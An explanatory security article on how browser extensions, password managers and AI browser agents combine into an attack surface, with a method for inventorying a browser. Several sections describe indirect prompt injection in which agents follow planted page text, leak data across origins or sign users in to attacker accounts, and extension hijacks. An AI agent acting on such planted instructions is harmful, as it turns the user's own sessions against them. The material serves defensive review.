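# Browser extensions, password managers and AI agents as a combined attack surface

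## What extensions, password managers and AI agents can do in a browser

An attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can influence a system. A web browser's attack surface includes more than the browser maker's own code. Many people install extensions, which are third-party programs such as ad blockers and grammar checkers, and many keep their logins in a password manager that runs as an extension. They stay signed in to mail, shops and banks for weeks at a time. Since 2025, a growing number have also used a browser agent, an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for the user.

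Extensions, password managers and AI agents share one browser, and what one of them does can change what another reads or fills in. An attacker who controls only a comment on a web page, or one minor extension, may therefore reach an account through a route, meaning a chain of steps each of which the browser permits. Tracing routes takes some knowledge of how sign-in works, what extensions are allowed to do, when a password manager releases a password and how an agent chooses its next click.

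### Sign-in, sessions and origins

When a user signs in to a webmail site with a password, the browser sends the password to the site's server over an encrypted connection, and the server checks it against its own record. Many sites then require a second proof, such as a code from a phone. If the checks succeed, the server generates a long random identifier, records which account it belongs to, and returns it in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and attaches to later requests to that site. The next time the user opens the inbox, the browser sends the cookie, and the server looks up the identifier and returns the messages without needing the password again. This state is called an authenticated session, and it usually lasts until the cookie expires or the user signs out.

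A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can often open the inbox without the password or phone code, because the server already checked both and now checks only the identifier. Some sites also check for a change of device, or require the password again before a sensitive change. Session files therefore need the same care as passwords. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, a help page for users of the discontinued browser, warns against sharing cookie or session files with others.

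An attacker can also use a session without copying the cookie. If software inside the user's browser opens the mail site, the browser attaches the cookie automatically, and the server receives a request much like any the user makes. Sites can hide a cookie from scripts in their pages with a setting called HttpOnly, which blocks a common kind of theft but doesn't prevent this use of the session.

Browsers use the same-origin policy to restrict what one site's code can do to another site. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes the policy as preventing code from one origin from reading or operating content from another. The password manager 1Password relies on this to protect the menu of matching logins that it shows beneath a sign-in field. The menu appears within the page of, say, a shop, but it sits in an iframe (a page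 embedded in another page) and its content comes from the extension's own files, so it has the extension's origin. The shop's scripts can move the iframe or lay something over it, but the browser stops them from reading the login names inside or pressing the buttons.

The policy applies to code in web pages. A user can read two tabs and copy text from one to the other, and browsers grant some software similar freedom.

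### Extensions

Every extension has a manifest, a file where its developer declares the permissions it needs. Some permissions cover browser functions, such as opening tabs or saving downloads. Host permissions specify the sites where the extension may work, from a single address to all sites. Chrome lets users limit this access later, for example to chosen sites or to pages where they click the extension's icon.

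Claude in Chrome, a browser agent that the AI company Anthropic distributes as an extension, has fifteen permissions in its manifest. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* gives a reason for each. The "scripting" permission lets Claude read text on web pages, and "debugger" lets it click, type and take screenshots. Both permissions allow more than these stated uses. An extension with "scripting" can insert code into any page it has host access to, and one with "debugger" can use the control interface that web developers use to inspect and operate a page. Chrome's own warnings describe an extension's access more bluntly. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the prompt for OpenAI's agent may include "Read and change all your data on all websites".

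An extension acts on a page mainly through content scripts, which are code that runs inside the pages a user visits. By default, a content script shares the page's text, fields and buttons with the site, but the site can't access the script's variables. Despite this isolation, the script can read an open email, record what the user types and change what the page displays. A developer can instead run the script as part of the page, in what Chrome calls the main world. There it can replace the site's functions, and the browser treats its actions as the site's.

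Other permissions let an extension supply rules that block requests between browser and server, redirect them or change their headers, the lines of technical information sent with each request and response. Anthropic's extension uses such a rule to identify itself to the company's servers. Such rules can also remove a header that a site uses to tell the browser which scripts to refuse. An extension with the "cookies" permission and access to a site can read that site's session cookie, even if HttpOnly hides it from page scripts.

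An extension's content scripts exchange messages with its background program through a channel that the browser provides. 1Password uses this channel rather than events inside the page so that a site's scripts cannot intercept or forge the messages. An extension's manifest can also name websites or other extensions that may contact it. In Chrome, an extension whose manifest names none cannot receive messages from websites, but it can receive them from any other extension if its developer wrote code to do so. The browser gives the receiver the sender's address, which identifies the page when the message comes from a website. If another extension runs a content script as part of that page, the script's messages carry the same address. Native messaging connects an extension to programs on the computer, and 1Password's desktop app checks the extension's identifier before it accepts such a connection.

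An ad blocker, probably the most familiar type of extension, normally holds several of these powers at once.

| Capability | What it allows | Does an ad blocker normally hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Host permissions for all sites | Work on any page the user opens | Yes, though simple blocking can work without them |
| Isolated content scripts | Read and change page content, including typed text | Yes, to hide the gaps that ads leave |
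| Content scripts that run as part of the page | Replace the site's own functions | Often, to disable advertising scripts |
| Network rules | Block, redirect or rewrite requests | Yes, for its main job |
| Cookie access | Read session cookies on permitted sites | Seldom |
| Messages from websites | Take requests from named sites | Seldom |
| Debugger | Operate a tab as a developer tool would | No |
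| Native messaging | Exchange data with programs on the computer | No |

An ad blocker needs broad access to do its job, so that access alone doesn't make it suspect. But a hostile extension could use the same access to read mail in an open tab.

### Password managers

A password manager keeps logins, card numbers and other secrets in an encrypted store called a vault. The user opens it with an account password, or with a fingerprint or similar check on a device already set up. While the manager is locked, the stored copy is unreadable. Once unlocked, the manager can decrypt and fill items without the account password until the user locks it or a timer runs out. 1Password's desktop app and browser extension can lock and unlock together, so unlocking the app to look up a Wi-Fi code can also unlock the extension.

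Autofill enters a password manager's saved values into a web form. The manager stores a site address with each login and compares it with the page's address before offering the login. This comparison catches a counterfeit bank address with one wrong letter, which a person may overlook. 1Password also checks iframes within a page and will not fill a login in one whose origin doesn't match the saved address. A page may still pass the check if an attacker controls a subdomain of the real site or has compromised part of the site.

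Card numbers and identity details aren't tied to a particular site, so a password manager can't protect them by matching the site's web address. For cards, 1Password always shows a confirmation that the page can't hide or cover. For names and postal addresses, the confirmation is off by default.

1Password never fills a form without input from the user, even when only one login matches. After that input, it fills the form and, unless the user changes the setting, submits it too. The company considers its protection to end once the password is filled. The site's scripts can then read the password as if the user had typed it, and so can the content scripts of any other extension with access to that site. 1Password says it assumes that users trust their browser and other extensions, and it advises people who need extensions they don't trust to consider a separate browser profile for the password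 manager.

Many password managers also have a website where customers can view and edit their vaults. An unlocked extension may sign the browser in to that website automatically, without the user typing the account password, as 1Password's can. The whole vault can then be browsed on an ordinary web page, whereas autofill supplies only one login at a time.

### Browser agents

A browser agent works in a cycle of observing, planning and acting. As *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the agent gathers the content of the current page and sends it, with the user's task, to a large language model. The model replies with an instruction, such as to click a certain button. The agent carries out the instruction, looks at the changed page and starts again. Booking a flight may take dozens of rounds.

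An AI agent's model acts on the browser only through the surrounding software, which Iqbal calls the harness. The model receives a screenshot, text derived from the page's code, or both. When it works from text, the harness numbers every element, and the model answers with an action and a number. When it works from a screenshot, it gives the coordinates of a point on the screen. The harness then performs the click. The harness can therefore enforce limits on what the agent may do, outside the model.

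An agent's access depends on where it runs. An agent built into the browser works in the user's own tabs and sessions. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that the agent can use the same sites as the user, "including sites you're signed into". An agent added as an extension has much the same access, within the limits of its permissions. An agent in a separate clean browser starts with no cookies or saved logins. If that browser runs on the user's computer, the agent can still reach local files, according to Shapira and colleagues. It cannot reach them if the browser runs on a remote machine.

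A browser that starts with no sign-ins can acquire them as an agent uses it. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and has its own cookies but none of the user's tabs, extensions or existing sign-ins, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. When a task needs an account, the user types the password into a special form that the model cannot see, and the sign-in persists for later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that OpenAI does not store the password, but the session remains on a computer at OpenAI. Users can end the session by clearing the site's cookies in the settings, according to go9x's *What Is the ChatGPT Browser and How Does It Work?* Credential brokers, which sign an agent in to a site without showing it the password, also leave a session behind.

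Several products can also work in more than one browser. Google's Gemini Spark can work in the user's local Chrome and may switch to a remote browser if the computer goes to sleep. Anthropic's Claude Cowork can use either Chrome or a browser inside the Claude desktop app. Reviewers therefore need a record of which browser performs the task as well as the product's name.

### The main products in late 2026

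| Product | Form | Sessions at the start of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome (auto browse) | Built into the browser | The user's |
| Copilot Cowork in Microsoft Edge | Built into the browser | The user's |
| Perplexity's Comet | Built into the browser | The user's |
| Claude in Chrome | Extension | The user's |
| OpenAI's extension for Chrome | Extension | The user's |
| Browser in the ChatGPT desktop app | Separate, on the user's computer | Its own |
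| ChatGPT cloud browser | Separate, remote | Its own |

Product names in this market change quickly, and much of the security research covers products that have since been discontinued. OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. Nine months later, Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) reported its closure and concluded that the stand-alone AI browser had failed, though its functions survived in other products. OpenAI set August 9, 2026 as Atlas's last day and directed users to its desktop app and Chrome extension. OpenAI had already merged Operator, an agent that Shapira and colleagues tested, into ChatGPT in 2025.

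The ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser keeps its state separate from the user's Chrome profile. However, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists password management and extensions among its features, so a user can still combine extensions, saved passwords and an AI agent in that browser. For work in the user's regular Chrome, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes an extension instead. OpenAI's pages refer to a "Codex Chrome extension" in some places and a "ChatGPT Chrome extension" in others, so it is useful to record an extension's identifier as well as its name. Moon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* that the ChatGPT extension gained the ability to compare information across open tabs in October 2026. Rijo (2026) found in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that Work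 mode can send messages, complete forms and download files in those tabs, whereas Chat mode only reads them.

Perplexity's Comet browser still exists, although Clubic described it as stalled in July 2026. In September, Perplexity began charging credits for Comet's browser control, and paying users complained (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). A new iPhone version followed in October (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*). At the end of November, Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported a lawsuit alleging that Comet's switch for access to browsing history does not work. Dia, another browser with a built-in agent, has turned towards business customers.

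Microsoft has instead put more of its agent into an established browser. Nopanen tried the feature in August and reports in *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026) that it opens a hidden tab in Edge and works there with the user's own sign-ins, while the user follows progress in a chat. It stays off until an administrator enables it. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), users could start it from the sidebar of Edge for Business by November, and Microsoft is previewing separate browser windows for other companies' agents.

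### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means placing text in content an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a recipe for lentil soup, and a visitor has left a comment below the recipe asking any AI that summarises the page to bring up penguins. The agent ends its summary with a remark about penguins, even though the user didn't ask for one and the visitor has no authority over the agent.

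The trick works because the model receives the user's task and the page's words together, as language, and has no dependable way to tell whose instructions to follow. Websites have long filtered out executable code that visitors post in comments, but a request in plain English contains no code, so it passes the filter. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer, only a place to put words that the agent will read, such as a review, an email or an advertisement. Iqbal cites measurements that found third-party content on 92% of web pages. Iqbal also planted attacks in 1,091 captured copies of real pages, and 73.1% of the attacks got past the planning stage of a conventional agent.

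The penguin example is harmless. The harm can be serious in an authenticated session, because the agent may have access to the user's mail or documents when it reads the comment. Google's help page gives the example of an agent that takes private information from a user's email and posts it on a public website. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority leads the program to use it.

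Older browser safeguards give less protection against attacks through agents than their designers intended. Browsers block some sensitive operations until the user clicks, because a click is assumed to show a person's intent, but that assumption is weaker when an agent can click. Iqbal quotes the browser maker Brave, which considers the same-origin policy "effectively useless" once an agent obeys instructions in a page. The agent can read instructions in a comment on one site and then open another site itself. The browser attaches the user's cookie to that request, even though no code has crossed from one origin to the other.

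## Why approving each component separately misses the routes between them

A review of one component can show that it does what its developer intended. Whether that behaviour is safe also depends on the components around it, which the reviewer usually cannot see. The developer of an ad blocker does not know which AI agent a user will install next year, and the agent's vendor does not know which logins the user keeps in their password manager. Two lines of work from the late 1980s explain how a system can fail even though every part passes its own checks.

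### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes how a correct program destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics in its own directory, so they let it write to any file there. That directory also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

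Users could choose an output file, and the operating system correctly found that the compiler had permission to write in that file's directory. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission. The compiler could not specify which one it was using, so it wrote to the user's chosen file under its own permission.

According to Hardy, the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler the extra permission. To discover this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Adding an agent to a browser grants permission in a similar way. Extension and website developers made their decisions before the agent was added, and some of those decisions may no longer be safe.

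*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) calls an agentic browser "a textbook confused deputy", since it holds the user's cookies, sessions and stored credentials while page content can induce it to use them. This is harder to fix in an agent than in a compiler. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a reference the user supplied, and an ordinary user would have none for the billing file. An agent has no such separation between the user's task and the page's text, and it often has to choose which site to open next. The harness can still limit the agent to the sites a task needs, but someone has to decide which sites those are.

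### Secure parts that leak when joined

Designers of military computers in the 1980s wanted people with and without security clearance to share one machine. They expressed this aim as noninterference, which requires that nothing the cleared users do can change what the others see. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) explains that the original definition covered only deterministic systems, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way. Daryl McCullough extended it to systems that involve chance. In his version, whatever an uncleared user observes must remain possible if someone adds or removes secret inputs, though the secret outputs may change to match.

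In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough showed that systems with such a security property may lose it when someone connects them.

A small device illustrates the problem. It takes two secret bits, A and B, and generates a random bit, R. It sends R to a secret output and the following value to a public one, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match:

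public output = A ⊕ B ⊕ R

Anyone who sees only the public output learns nothing about A, because the random bit makes 0 and 1 equally likely. Now suppose that a technician runs a cable from the secret output back to input B. B then equals R, and the two cancel:

public output = A ⊕ R ⊕ R = A

The device now publishes the secret. The cable connects two secret points, so an inspector who checked only the cable would have no reason to object to it either.

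The cable creates feedback, in which an output returns as an input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are connected without feedback. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) proved that feedback is the only kind of connection that can break McCullough's extended version of noninterference. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) found that a wider family of properties generally holds when systems run side by side or in sequence, but not when designers add feedback.

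Some stricter security properties still hold when components are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness. McLean describes another, separability, which allows no interaction between secret and public activity. Whether a combination of secure parts is itself secure therefore depends on the property and on how the parts are connected.

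### What carries over to browsers

The confused deputy problem applies directly here. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input not influence trusted results.

The theorems about noninterference apply to browsers only by analogy. They concern mathematical models that divide all events into secret and public ones, and they address whether a leak is possible, whereas a browser reviewer also needs to know how likely it is. Extension stores and password manager vendors don't try to prove noninterference, so no theorem shows that a browser loses it. But the theorems do mean that a reviewer can't conclude the combination is safe just because every component passed. Feedback is also normal in a browser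 with an agent, because the agent reads the results of its own clicks, including anything an extension has altered on the page.

Veronese, Farinier and colleagues (2022) point out in *WebSpec* that experts typically evaluate new browser functions in isolation. HttpOnly, which is meant to hide cookies from scripts, had been in use for eight years when researchers discovered that a page's script could read the protected cookies from server response headers. Veronese and colleagues built a formal model of the browser and wrote ten rules that should hold whichever functions a site uses. An automated search of the model found two new flaws caused by interactions between functions, along with several known ones. The model covers functions such as cookies, scripts and frames, but not extensions, vaults or agents.

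More recent tests involve agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent new abilities. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched 13,598 skills that the marketplace ClawHub had labelled clean and found 612 chains in which one skill's output could lead an agent to misuse another. They planted text where the first skill in each chain would read it, gave the agent an ordinary task and recorded whether the agent carried out the harmful step. Across nine pairings of agent software and model, 79.2% of the attacks succeeded.

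One chain joined a skill that reads Outlook mail to a skill that sends email. The researchers asked the agent to check the mail and handle what was needed. It followed the instructions in a phishing message and sent confidential contract amounts to the attacker. The message named the sending skill, so this attacker knew what the user had installed.

A Cisco scanner that checks skills one at a time rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains. It flagged at least one skill in 522 others, and labels were incomplete for the remaining six. Better review of individual skills would therefore have given some warning about most of the chains, but a warning about one skill doesn't identify the chain. *CompoSkill* (2026) cites a study of linked agent protocols that recorded 30 failures that appeared only when the protocols were combined.

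These rates don't transfer to browser extensions. Extensions have a sandbox, a permission system and, in Chrome's store, mandatory review, while skills generally have none of these (*Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026). The skills experiments show that the failure occurs in practice when an agent passes information between components that reviewers cleared separately.

### What each reviewer assumes

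*Computer aided formal security analysis of the Web* (Veronese, 2024) traces flaws in how web functions interact to specifications that rely on informal or unstated assumptions about other functions. The people who approve each browser component rely on similar assumptions about the components that others approve.

| Reviewer | Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension store | An extension can do no more than its own permissions allow | A browser agent that accepts commands from the extension |
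| Password manager vendor | The user trusts the browser and all other extensions, and the click that starts autofill expresses the user's wishes | A browser agent that clicks because a page told it to, or a hostile extension that reads the filled form |
| Agent vendor | Commands come from the user, who understands each request for approval | An extension that sends commands through a trusted page, or a website whose text influences the request |
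| Website | A valid cookie means that the user wants the action, and other sites cannot read the response | A browser agent that acts for an outsider and carries data between sites |

An extension store can check whether the permissions in a manifest suit the extension's purpose, but the manifest doesn't show what other software will do at the extension's request. *Open Sesame!* describes the ClaudeBleed case, in which an extension with no declared permissions could direct Claude in Chrome to open the user's private files.

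1Password states what it assumes about the browser and other extensions, so a reviewer can check that assumption against a particular installation. Requiring user input for autofill was a sound defence when websites were the main threat, but an agent may be able to click in the user's place. Researchers demonstrated the wider danger by using Comet to reach a 1Password vault.

Agent vendors depend heavily on the user's approval and on classifiers (programs that try to detect malicious text). *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that users may not understand what they are approving on a complex page, and that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to financial accounts. An attacker may also influence the description the user sees, and *The Verifiable Action Card* concludes that approval then "conveys no security".

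Websites rely on the same-origin policy to keep their pages separate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested whether agents preserve that separation. In one experiment, they placed a private page, such as an insurance account, in an iframe on a page from another origin. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on the outer page. The agent copied private data from the iframe into the outer page in every run, even with no attacker involved. They saw no such leak when the agent visited the two pages one after the other without planted text.

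### The Trail of Bits model

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits proposed a way to trace these failures. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides a browser and its surroundings into four trust zones, with the principle that data should move between zones only under control. The chat context holds the agent's conversation and working state. Third-party servers run the language model. Browsing origins are the websites that hold the user's data, and each is its own zone. The external network is everything else, including pages and documents that attackers control.

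Each tool an agent can use moves data between zones. Trail of Bits names four kinds of movement that become violations if the browser doesn't control them.

| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat | The agent reads an attacker's PDF |
| CTX_IN, "context in" | From the user's websites into the chat | The agent opens private mail |
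| REV_CTX_IN, "reverse context in" | From the chat into the user's websites or browsing history | The agent signs the user in to a site |
| CTX_OUT, "context out" | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens a web address that contains private data |

INJECTION alone lets an attacker change what the agent tells the user. In one demonstration, a planted document led an agent to report that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. An attacker who also had CTX_OUT could extract the contents of the chat. With CTX_IN as well, the attacker could have the agent fetch data from a site where the user was signed in, then extract that data too.

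A less obvious attack chained INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN. A malicious page contained a sign-in link for an account that the attacker controlled. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account. If the user mistook the account for their own and entered anything there, the attacker could see it without having to steal a session.

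In another demonstration, a direct message on Instagram caused an agent to collect contact names and pieces of other messages. The attacker's text and the user's private data were on the same site, and the agent could send the data out through Instagram's own chat. A rule that only stops data from crossing between origins would not block this attack. The researchers could also get around lists of approved addresses by leaking data through lookups of made-up subdomains and through search queries.

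Trail of Bits showed that such chains worked in several products but reports no success rates. It doesn't name the products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers can't tell from the article whether a particular browser was affected or has since changed.

The model also has no zone for extensions or the password vault, but a reviewer can add both. An extension that can command the agent is another source of INJECTION and needs no malicious web page. An unlocked vault makes REV_CTX_IN more powerful because the agent may be able to sign in to sites where the user had no open session. CTX_IN can then follow on each of those sites.

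### Counting routes in an invented browser

Suppose that outsiders can write to five places that an agent reads: the user's inbox, calendar invitations, comments on shared documents, product reviews and a public bug tracker. The user is signed in to eight accounts. If text in any of the five places could lead the agent to any of the eight accounts, there are 5 × 8 = 40 routes.

The user then unlocks a vault with 120 logins, including those for the eight accounts. If the agent can use the vault to sign in, the number of accounts within reach rises from 8 to 120. The browser also has ten other extensions. If all of them can command the agent, the number of starting points rises from 5 to 15.

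| Browser | Starting points | Accounts within reach | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and signed-in accounts | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| With the vault unlocked | 5 | 120 | 600 |
| With ten commanding extensions as well | 15 | 120 | 1,800 |

A component review of the final browser lists 12 items: the agent, the password manager and the ten extensions. Saving one more login adds 15 routes but leaves the list at 12 items. Installing one more extension of the same kind adds one item and 120 routes.

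The count also shows which changes close the most routes. Locking the vault reduces the 1,800 routes to 15 × 8 = 120, provided the user is still signed in to only the original eight accounts. Preventing extensions from commanding the agent, with the vault still unlocked, reduces them to 600. Doing both brings the total back to 40. Each change closes many routes because those routes share a cause.

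These figures are all upper bounds, because a site may require a code from the user's phone, the password manager may ask for confirmation, or the agent may refuse. Li and colleagues had the same problem with skills. When they linked every output to every input that could accept its type of data, 1,062 popular skills produced 1,047,207 links. Their own method, which also checked whether the agent could see the output and supply the input before looking for harmful chains, returned 13 such chains.

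The 13 chains are not a complete count either. Li and colleagues tested 500 randomly chosen raw links on three kinds of agent software, and 18.2% of the 1,500 tests succeeded. Their stricter search produces a short list of serious candidates but apparently misses other links that can work. A browser reviewer also has to choose between a long list of routes, many of which don't work, and a short list that omits some that do.

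The number of routes also doesn't determine how likely it is that at least one works. Suppose each of the 1,800 routes had a 0.1% chance of working in a given month. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 83%. If they all depended on one flaw with a 0.1% chance of being present, the chance would be 0.1%. Real routes lie somewhere between these extremes, and the count alone isn't enough to work out where.

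### What an agent adds to a hostile extension

A hostile extension with access to every site can already read mail and record passwords, so a sceptic may reasonably ask what an attacker would gain by also using the agent.

The agent adds fairly little for that extension. It may save the attacker from writing separate code for each website, since an agent can navigate an unfamiliar page from a general instruction. Suppose four of the ten extensions in the invented browser have full access to all sites. Their 4 × 8 = 32 routes to the signed-in accounts would remain if the user removed the agent. A review should count these routes as ordinary extension risk and should not claim that a change to the agent closes them.

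The agent matters more for the other six. An extension with access to one site, or to none, normally cannot read the user's mail. But if it can command an agent with access to the mail, its own permissions no longer limit what it can reach. The store may therefore have reviewed the extension accurately and still misjudged the risk.

The agent also lets outsiders attack without having an extension in the browser. The Instagram attack needed only a direct message. Before browser agents, an outsider who could only send a message would usually have needed a flaw in the website or a user they could deceive.

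### One weak part or many routes

Another objection is that the agent is simply the new weak component, and the sensible response is to fix it. On this view, multiplying starting points by accounts counts one problem 1,800 times.

Wang and colleagues built test pages that paired ten kinds of private site, such as banking and email, with five kinds of page where an attacker could place text, giving 50 combinations. In each test, the user had the agent handle private data on one page and then visited the page with the attacker's text. On Atlas, which has since been discontinued, the planted text caused at least one leak in three attempts for 48 of the 50 combinations, and 99 of the 150 attempts succeeded. The private data was already in the agent's history, so the agent didn't have to sign in anywhere.

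The results also suggest that the violations share a cause. Wang and colleagues added a control to BrowserOS that labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different one, and this single control eliminated every violation in the benchmark. However, it would not stop an attack that stays within a single site, and it depends on the user refusing unsafe requests.

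So the consequences multiply, though they may have few causes. They multiply only where the components are connected. If the agent cannot open the bank's site, there are no routes to the bank, whatever the other numbers are.

Fixing the agent alone is still difficult because no vendor can reliably make a model ignore instructions in what it reads. Checks in the surrounding software help, but in the skills experiments, the agent software with a gateway between skills still carried out 71.7% of the attacks, compared with 86.0% for the software with the highest rate. The weakness also lies partly in the browser setup, since the same agent could not reach any of the 120 accounts in a browser with no sign-ins, vault or other extensions. The agent's vendor cannot see which of these a user has added, so whoever manages the browser has to review that part.

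## Listing what is installed and which extensions could turn hostile

A review of a browser starts with a list of the extensions, the agent, the password vault and the accounts where the user is signed in. This order makes it easier to trace attack routes later, since an attacker who starts from an extension may go through the agent or the vault to reach an account. Each browser profile has its own extensions, cookies and settings, so each needs its own list.

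### The inventory

The example entries below are for the invented browser with 120 saved logins and eight signed-in accounts.

Chrome's extensions page lists every extension in the profile, and the details view shows each one's version, permissions and site access. In developer mode, the page also shows each extension's identifier, a string of 32 letters that stays the same if the publisher renames the extension. Security researchers publish the identifiers of hostile extensions, so a reviewer can check the list against their reports. The store page shows the publisher and the date of the latest update, but it doesn't list earlier publishers, so a reviewer can only notice a change of publisher by writing down the current one and comparing it at the next review. An agent or password manager that runs as an extension belongs in this part of the list too.

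| Extension | Publisher | Permissions | Site access | Latest update | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot tool (identifier noted) | New name since March | Scripting, tabs, downloads | All sites | Version 4.2, November 3, 2026 | Twice a month |

The screenshot tool has a new publisher name, which may mean that someone bought it. It can also read every page the user opens, which is a lot of access for a tool they need twice a month.

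The agent's entry should list the browser the agent works in and the most powerful mode the user can switch on. For the ChatGPT extension, that is Work mode, even if the user mostly uses Chat mode.

| Agent | Browser | Mode | Tools in that mode | Site access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT extension for Chrome | The user's regular profile | Work | Read tabs, complete forms, send messages, download files | All sites |

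For the vault, the most important entry is how long it stays unlocked. If a 30-minute timer counts only idle time, a vault that the user opens at nine may stay unlocked until they stop work. The reviewer should therefore read the setting and also ask when the user last had to unlock the vault.

| Password manager | Logins | Locks after | Also unlocks with | Vault website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password extension | 120 | 30 idle minutes | The desktop app | Signs in automatically |

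Signed-in accounts take longer to find. The browser's settings list the sites that have stored cookies, but the user never had an account on many of them. The reviewer has to open the likely ones and check whether the user is signed in. Email is the first account to check, because someone who can read a user's mail can often reset the passwords for that user's other accounts.

| Account | What it gives access to | Session ends | Actions that need the password again |
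|---|---|---|---|
| Personal webmail | Mail, and reset links for the other seven accounts | When the user signs out | Changing the password or recovery phone |

### Why approval at installation does not last

The inventory describes the browser only on the day it was made. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so a month later the user may be running code that no one in the household or company has looked at.

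Urban VPN Proxy is a free extension that hides a user's network address. On July 9, 2025, its publisher released version 5.5.0, which also collected the user's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI services. The extension ran scripts as part of the chat page and replaced the page's functions for sending and receiving data. It collected conversations even when the VPN was off, and users could stop the collection only by uninstalling the extension. Koi, a company that sells extension monitoring, found the same code in the publisher's other extensions. Their eight store listings had just over 8 million users in total, though someone who used two of them would be counted twice.

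The publisher had disclosed some of this in its consent prompt, which mentioned "ChatAI communication", and in its privacy policy, which said that it disclosed AI prompts for marketing analytics. But it declared in the store listing that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses, and people who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent prompt. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls the case a grey area, in which the publisher technically discloses something most users would never knowingly accept. Seven of the eight listings had a "Featured" badge from Google or Microsoft, so a badge is weak evidence that an extension is safe.

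An honest publisher can also lose control of its extension. In December 2024, an employee of the data security company Cyberhaven received a phishing email that appeared to come from the Chrome Web Store. The employee authorised an application that could publish to the store on the company's behalf. Cyberhaven said the employee's account had multi-factor sign-in, but the authorisation page did not trigger it. The attacker released a version that stole cookies and sessions, mainly to take over Facebook advertising accounts. The extension had about 400,000 users, and the malicious version was available for about a day.

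Other attackers have waited years before turning their extensions hostile. A group that Koi named ShadyPanda ran five extensions as ordinary products, three of them since 2018 or 2019. In mid-2024, when the five had more than 300,000 users, the group released an update that checked its server for new code every hour. Chrome's store rules restrict code that an extension fetches after review, but the update included its own interpreter to run it. The fetched code collected users' complete browsing histories. It behaved normally whenever someone opened the browser's developer tools, so a reviewer using those tools could have seen nothing wrong.

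The same publisher had five more extensions in Edge's store, with over 4 million users, and these were still available when Koi published its findings. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025) relayed the findings on December 3, 2025. Koi counts both groups in its headline total of 4.3 million infected users, although it describes only two of these five extensions as comprehensive spyware. One of the two, WeTab, had 3 million users and recorded their page visits, searches and mouse clicks. An earlier ShadyPanda extension had also sent cookies from certain sites to an outside server. Koi warns that the hourly code could steal passwords or take over sessions, but does not report seeing this happen.

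Attackers can gain users more quickly by buying an existing extension than by building an audience for a new one. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reported on August 27 that the security company Socket had found 18 hostile Chrome extensions and one for Edge. The attackers had created 14 of them and acquired five from legitimate developers, according to CyberInsider, and they added malware only after the extensions had gained users' trust. Socket calls the operation Superior.

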